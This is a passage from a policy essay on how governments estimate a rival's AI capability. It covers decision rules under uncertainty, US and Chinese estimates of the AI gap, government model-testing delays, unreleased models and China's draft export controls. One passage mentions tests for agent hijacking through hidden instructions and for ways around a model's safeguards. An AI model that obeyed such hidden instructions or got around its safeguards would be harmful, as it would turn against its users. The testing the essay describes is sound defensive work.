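Suppose the government takes "unknown upper bound" to mean no upper bound, and adds a fourth possibility, a model that defeats every defence and causes a loss of 1,000. The worst cases are now 1,000 for doing nothing, 1,010 for securing key networks and 1,035 for the crash programme. The worst-case rule, which previously favoured the most expensive defence, now favours no defence, because nothing works in the worst case and doing nothing is cheapest. The expected-loss rule is steadier. If the fourth possibility has a 1% chance and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the expected losses are about 40 for doing nothing,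 27 for securing key networks and 45 for the crash programme, so securing key networks is still best.

A state can't get useful advice from assuming that its rival's ability is unlimited. It has to assume some limit, and it needs evidence about where that limit lies. Chip counts and worst-case fine-tuning provide some evidence. They don't give a precise ceiling, but they make some outcomes much less likely than others.

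A government can also limit its losses without knowing how capable the rival could become. If it keeps copies of its records on machines with no network connection, even a brilliant hacker can't destroy them remotely. It can estimate what it stands to lose much better than how good the rival's model will be.

The 20% in the example is a guess, and a defender of the worst-case rule can fairly object to it. Nobody has a long record of how much rivals' models improved in secret. According to *War and chance* (2019), a book on uncertainty in foreign policy, the most important uncertainties in international politics are inherently subjective, but analysts can still assess them in a clear and structured way. A government can at least ask how wrong its guess would have to be to change the decision. In the example, it would have to think a large improvement about four times as likely as it does.

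A government can also choose cautiously without estimating probabilities, by picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that future. If the government does nothing and the improvement is large, it loses 100 when it could have lost 35, a regret of 65. The crash programme has a regret of 35 if there is little improvement. Securing key networks never has a regret above 10, so the rule favours it. A government that won't guess at the odds can therefore be cautious without planning only for the worst outcome.

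The expected-loss rule also has a weakness, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss can dominate the sum. Suppose that a large improvement would do far more damage, with a loss of 400 if the government did nothing and 150 if it had secured its key networks. At the same 20% chance, the expected losses of those two choices would be 90 and 39. The crash programme, at 35, would then be the best choice under both rules. The case for assuming the worst is therefore sound when the possible harm is very large compared with the cost of preventing it and the prevention works.

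The two rules also agree when a precaution is cheap and useful in every case. Running a rival's open-weight model at several token budgets costs at most a few thousand dollars, and fixing known flaws in software helps against hackers of any skill. If securing key networks left a loss of 30 instead of 40 after a large improvement, it would beat the crash programme under both rules.

They disagree most about actions that are expensive, hard to reverse and likely to provoke the rival, such as a preventive attack or a race with few safety checks. For those actions, the example makes the worst-case rule look better than it should, because it fixes the loss from the crash programme at 35. The security dilemma suggests that the rival would respond in kind. If that response added 20 to the government's losses, the crash programme would lead to a loss of 55 in every case. Securing key networks has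 a worst-case loss of 40, so a government that planned for the worst and took its rival's reaction into account would secure the networks instead.

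## How governments have treated estimates of rival AI in 2025 and 2026

A government that accepted the argument for assuming the worst would avoid precise estimates of a rival's AI, keep retesting the rival's models and refuse to sell it chips. In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China did only some of this. American officials and companies usually estimated their lead in months, and Chinese sources often gave a smaller figure. Neither government appears to have said publicly that the other's true ability was unknown.

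The period began with American policymakers underestimating DeepSeek. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its V3 and R1 models had surprised them, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. There had been public signs. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek since 2023, private analysts had written about its abilities, and some Pentagon staff had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024. The article recommends that US intelligence agencies regularly assess foreign technology and brief Congress once a year. A yearly briefing would probably have missed R1, which came out a month after V3.

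### Who gives which figure

In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Soon after Kimi K3 came out in July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave the same range on a Stanford podcast, and Sasha Baker, who has the same job at OpenAI, guessed about six months (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the Chinese lag at roughly 3 to 12 months over the previous two years.

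Chinese sources often gave smaller gaps. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. It also cited an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap had shrunk to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

| Who and when | Gap | Who benefits from the figure |
|---|---|---|
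| DeepSeek, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Nobody obvious, since it makes DeepSeek's product look worse |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | American developers, whose lead looks long |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Anyone who wants American AI to move faster |
| Remler, June 2026 | 3 to 12 months | Supporters of more government testing, which Remler recommends |
| Chhabra, summer 2026 | 6 to 9 months, or about 18 without distillation | Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants export controls |
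| Baker, summer 2026 | About 6 months | OpenAI, which also competes with them |
| Zhang Yaqin, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Chinese developers, and the state that owns China Daily |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | About 3% | Chinese AI firms looking for customers and investors |

The American companies' interest in their estimates doesn't make them wrong, and their range is close to CAISI's. Chhabra's figure of 18 months deserves more caution because it implies that distillation from American models has saved Chinese developers 9 to 12 months, and Chhabra gave no method for calculating that saving. The claim also supports what Anthropic asks of the government.

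Even statements against a company's interest are hard to interpret. Early in 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said the gap may be "actually widening", according to Remler. That is surprising from a company that had recently gone public, but Z.ai is also short of chips, and a widening gap is a good argument for getting more.

Some figures were out of date within weeks. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post on July 22, reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses. K3 ranked third in the world that month on one widely used index. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to *China closes the technology gap with the US* (ABC News, 2026).

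Gaps given as percentages are harder to use than gaps given in months, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a chess-style scale, ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 differ by 2.7%. Subtracting 1,000 from both makes the difference 8%, although the stronger model's odds of winning stay the same. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% as of March and described it as "effectively closed". Two months later, CAISI put the best Chinese model it had tested eight months behind.

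None of these figures accounts for what a released model might gain later. The ranges describe uncertainty about the present or variation in the past. Chhabra came closest by pointing out that a steady lead of six to nine months can still become dangerous, because the model that is nine months behind keeps getting better. Leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, but they were talking about AI in general rather than one rival's model.

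### Testing a new model within 72 hours

Remler thinks Washington should worry less about the size of the US lead and more about what Chinese models can do. Remler argues that policymakers become complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and that they can't learn from either change whether a Chinese model can run a cyberattack by itself.

Under Remler's plan, the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, would publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese release within 72 hours. Officials would receive any classified findings within 96 hours. The deadline would also apply to upgrades, such as the one from R1 to R1-0528, which more than doubled R1's score on CAISI's hacking challenges. Remler asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year to pay for the work.

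The proposal partly allows for later gains. Remler warns that findings about Chinese models have a "short shelf life", because a model too weak for autonomous hacking in early 2026 might have a capable successor by the end of the year. That proved a good guess within weeks of the report, when Kimi K3 finished AISI's simulated company network once.

By June the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months late. Testing has since become faster, although not consistently:

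| Model | Release | Published US government assessment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | September 30, 2025 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | September 30, 2025 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | A month or less |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 8, 2026 | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | A week later, with AISI | About 7 days |
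| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | September 17, 2026 | Between 17 and 47 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | None found by early December | More than 6 weeks |

None of these would have met Remler's deadline. The one still missing is for K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of a model the agencies had already tested. Old estimates are most likely to mislead for this kind of release.

Seventy-two hours is also too short for the most informative tests. A single run on AISI's hardest network can take more than half of that time, and worst-case fine-tuning probably wouldn't fit. The result would be a lower bound on the model's capability. Remler sets no date for retesting the model after outsiders have built better scaffolds for it.

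Remler's proposal for classified testing would help more with that problem. The national laboratories would test Chinese models on military planning, autonomous hacking and biological weapons design, where ordinary tests are likely to miss the most capability. The laboratories would use threat scenarios from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and would avoid sending sensitive questions through commercial cloud companies, which could log them.

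The 72-hour plan also has other purposes. Its minimum set of tests covers agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take control of an AI agent, ways around a model's safeguards, and censorship. These tests measure how safe a Chinese model is to use and provide little information about how strong it could become. Remler complains that late assessments let Chinese developers control the public story while American companies adopt their products. Even a government that knew a Chinese model's limits perfectly might still want the plan, to protect American sales.

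Washington may not have the staff to test rival models. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the government lacks its own dedicated capacity to test AI systems. Remler wrote in June that Britain's AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in any of its publications. That criticism was out of date by July, when AISI published the K3 assessment with CAISI.

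### How Chinese officials and writers assess American models

No Chinese agency appears to have published tests of American models comparable to CAISI's reports on Chinese ones. The most senior public assessment came in September 2026 from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. Chen warned that certain nations and groups could now carry out complex hacking, according to ABC News. Like Remler, he judged absolute ability, and his reported remarks do not estimate a gap or how much the models might improve.

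Chinese writers have also treated American estimates as political documents. In September the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) republished a translation of Remler's report as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). According to its preface, the "security threats" are there to lobby the American government to suppress China. After a list of programming scores, the translation adds that the gap is gradually narrowing. Remler's original has no such remark at that point, and its chart of hacking scores is titled "A Widening Cyber Gap".

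### Models that outsiders cannot test

The lag between two sides' released models may differ from the lag between their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The article relies on more than two dozen mostly anonymous sources, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Employees and researchers are now debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

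The effect on the lag is simple to calculate. Let L be the real lag, meaning the time between the day an American company finishes a model and the day a Chinese company finishes an equally able one. Let h be the time each company then waits before releasing its model. The lag that outsiders see is

public lag = L + h(China) − h(US)

Suppose the public lag is six months. If the American company waited four months before releasing its model and the Chinese company waited one, the real lag is 6 + 4 − 1, or nine months. If the waits were reversed, the real lag is three months. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would eventually match every public American model. The public lag would then disappear, even if the real lag was growing.

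American and Chinese developers both hold back some models before release, and outsiders can't reliably measure how long. Anthropic initially held back its Mythos model because of its hacking skills, and in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release two newer Anthropic models, according to Axios. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also kept stronger models private.

Security specialists have been more willing than officials to say that the gap between American and Chinese AI is uncertain. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models outside public view, so the actual gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios it was quite possible that China privately had some very good models, and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. Chow reported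 that Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said of the policy debate in July, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

Perez's wording, that the gap may be smaller or larger, is more useful than the worst-case version because it makes analysts consider both errors. Analysts who hear only that the gap may be smaller will plan for a stronger China. Mills's report suggests that the error currently runs in America's favour, but it gives no comparable information about Chinese laboratories.

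### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies, including models trained on the most sensitive national data and high-performing agents built for defence. It would restrict the other 26, which companies could export if they complied with the rules. The AI rules cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through a developer's programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

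To decide which models to restrict, the ministries had to define a strong model. The thresholds appear in 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese current affairs magazine. A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- the model ranks among the world's top ten

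Technology that a developer has already made public is exempt. Kimi K3 is above the limit on weights but is exempt because its weights are open, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 is not.

These conditions would handle gains made after release badly. DeepSeek's V3 was far below the limits on training operations and weights, and turning it into R1 hardly changed either number. If both had been closed models, only the ranking could have brought R1 under the controls. But a model's rank can also fall because others improve, as K3's did in two months, so a smaller closed model could drop out of the top ten and out of the controls without becoming any less capable.

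The draft also sets thresholds for agents, such as planning at least 20 steps or using at least 200 outside tools with high accuracy. These account better for post-release gains because they depend on the software around the model, so a new scaffold could push an old model past them.

The controls apply to China's own technology, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing judges American strength. Other motives explain most of the draft. 荣 traces it partly to Manus, a Chinese agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2–2.5 billion before Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The list also includes solar power and biomedicine, which have little to do with a rival's AI, and this points to industrial policy. Trade matters too. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing had recently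 agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator now at a think tank, warned that the draft showed how fragile the truce was.

Official explanations mix these motives. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the ministry's position that the revision is part of routine trade management and targets no particular country. Officials and experts in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) put national security and the protection of core technologies first. Five days after the draft, the commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

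Tighter controls could lead Chinese developers to publish fewer weights, which would make their models harder for foreigners to assess. The October draft does not restrict published weights, but in July the Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export controls that could change how they release weights. Chhabra also expects Beijing to become uneasy about publishing models that could hack Chinese infrastructure.

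### What the two governments did about the uncertainty

Chip sales are probably the best test of whether either government acts as if its rival's AI can improve without limit. Computing power is the one input to gains after release that Washington can partly control. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief. A government that expected unlimited gains from a rival's existing models would be unlikely to approve those sales.

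Beijing didn't act as if it were planning for an American model of unlimited strength either. A government doing so would presumably want every chip it could get, but no chips had arrived by June, because Chinese officials were quietly steering their large technology companies away from buying them in order to support domestic chipmakers. China accepted less computing power now in exchange for an industry that Washington can't cut off, betting that the gap will stay manageable in the meantime.

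In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would agree on a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups, and said the discussions were possible "because we are in the lead". He was more or less taking the published estimates at face value. The claim may also have been a negotiating position, since a government unsure of its lead has a reason to sound certain.

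The American policy closest to a worst-case rule is the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that speed wins and that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief found that the budget didn't match the strategy. The strategy also doesn't depend on the ceiling of a rival's capability being unknown, since a government that knew exactly how far ahead it was might still hurry to keep its lead. American military planners may have good reasons to care less about the precise lag than about other things, because armed forces take years to absorb a new model and a three-month lead matters little by comparison.

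The US government's approach is therefore closest to a bounded estimate with a small, informal margin. It states the gap in months, and its agencies test new Chinese models quickly enough to correct the figure a few times a year. It has not published an allowance for how much those models could improve with more training, or a schedule for retesting old ones. Britain's approach is similar on a smaller scale, although AISI's tests at several token budgets come nearer to a measured margin. China's public position is harder to classify. Its draft controls rely on fixed thresholds and published rankings, while Chen's warning about Claude and GPT concerns what the models can do now.

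This section relies only on what governments have made public. US intelligence agencies recorded their disagreements about the SA-5 and the Backfire in classified estimates, which historians read much later. In its public threat assessment of March 2026, the intelligence community called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said that it aimed to overtake the United States by 2030. A classified version could contain a range for the strength of Chinese models, or a dissent about whether anyone can estimate such a range.
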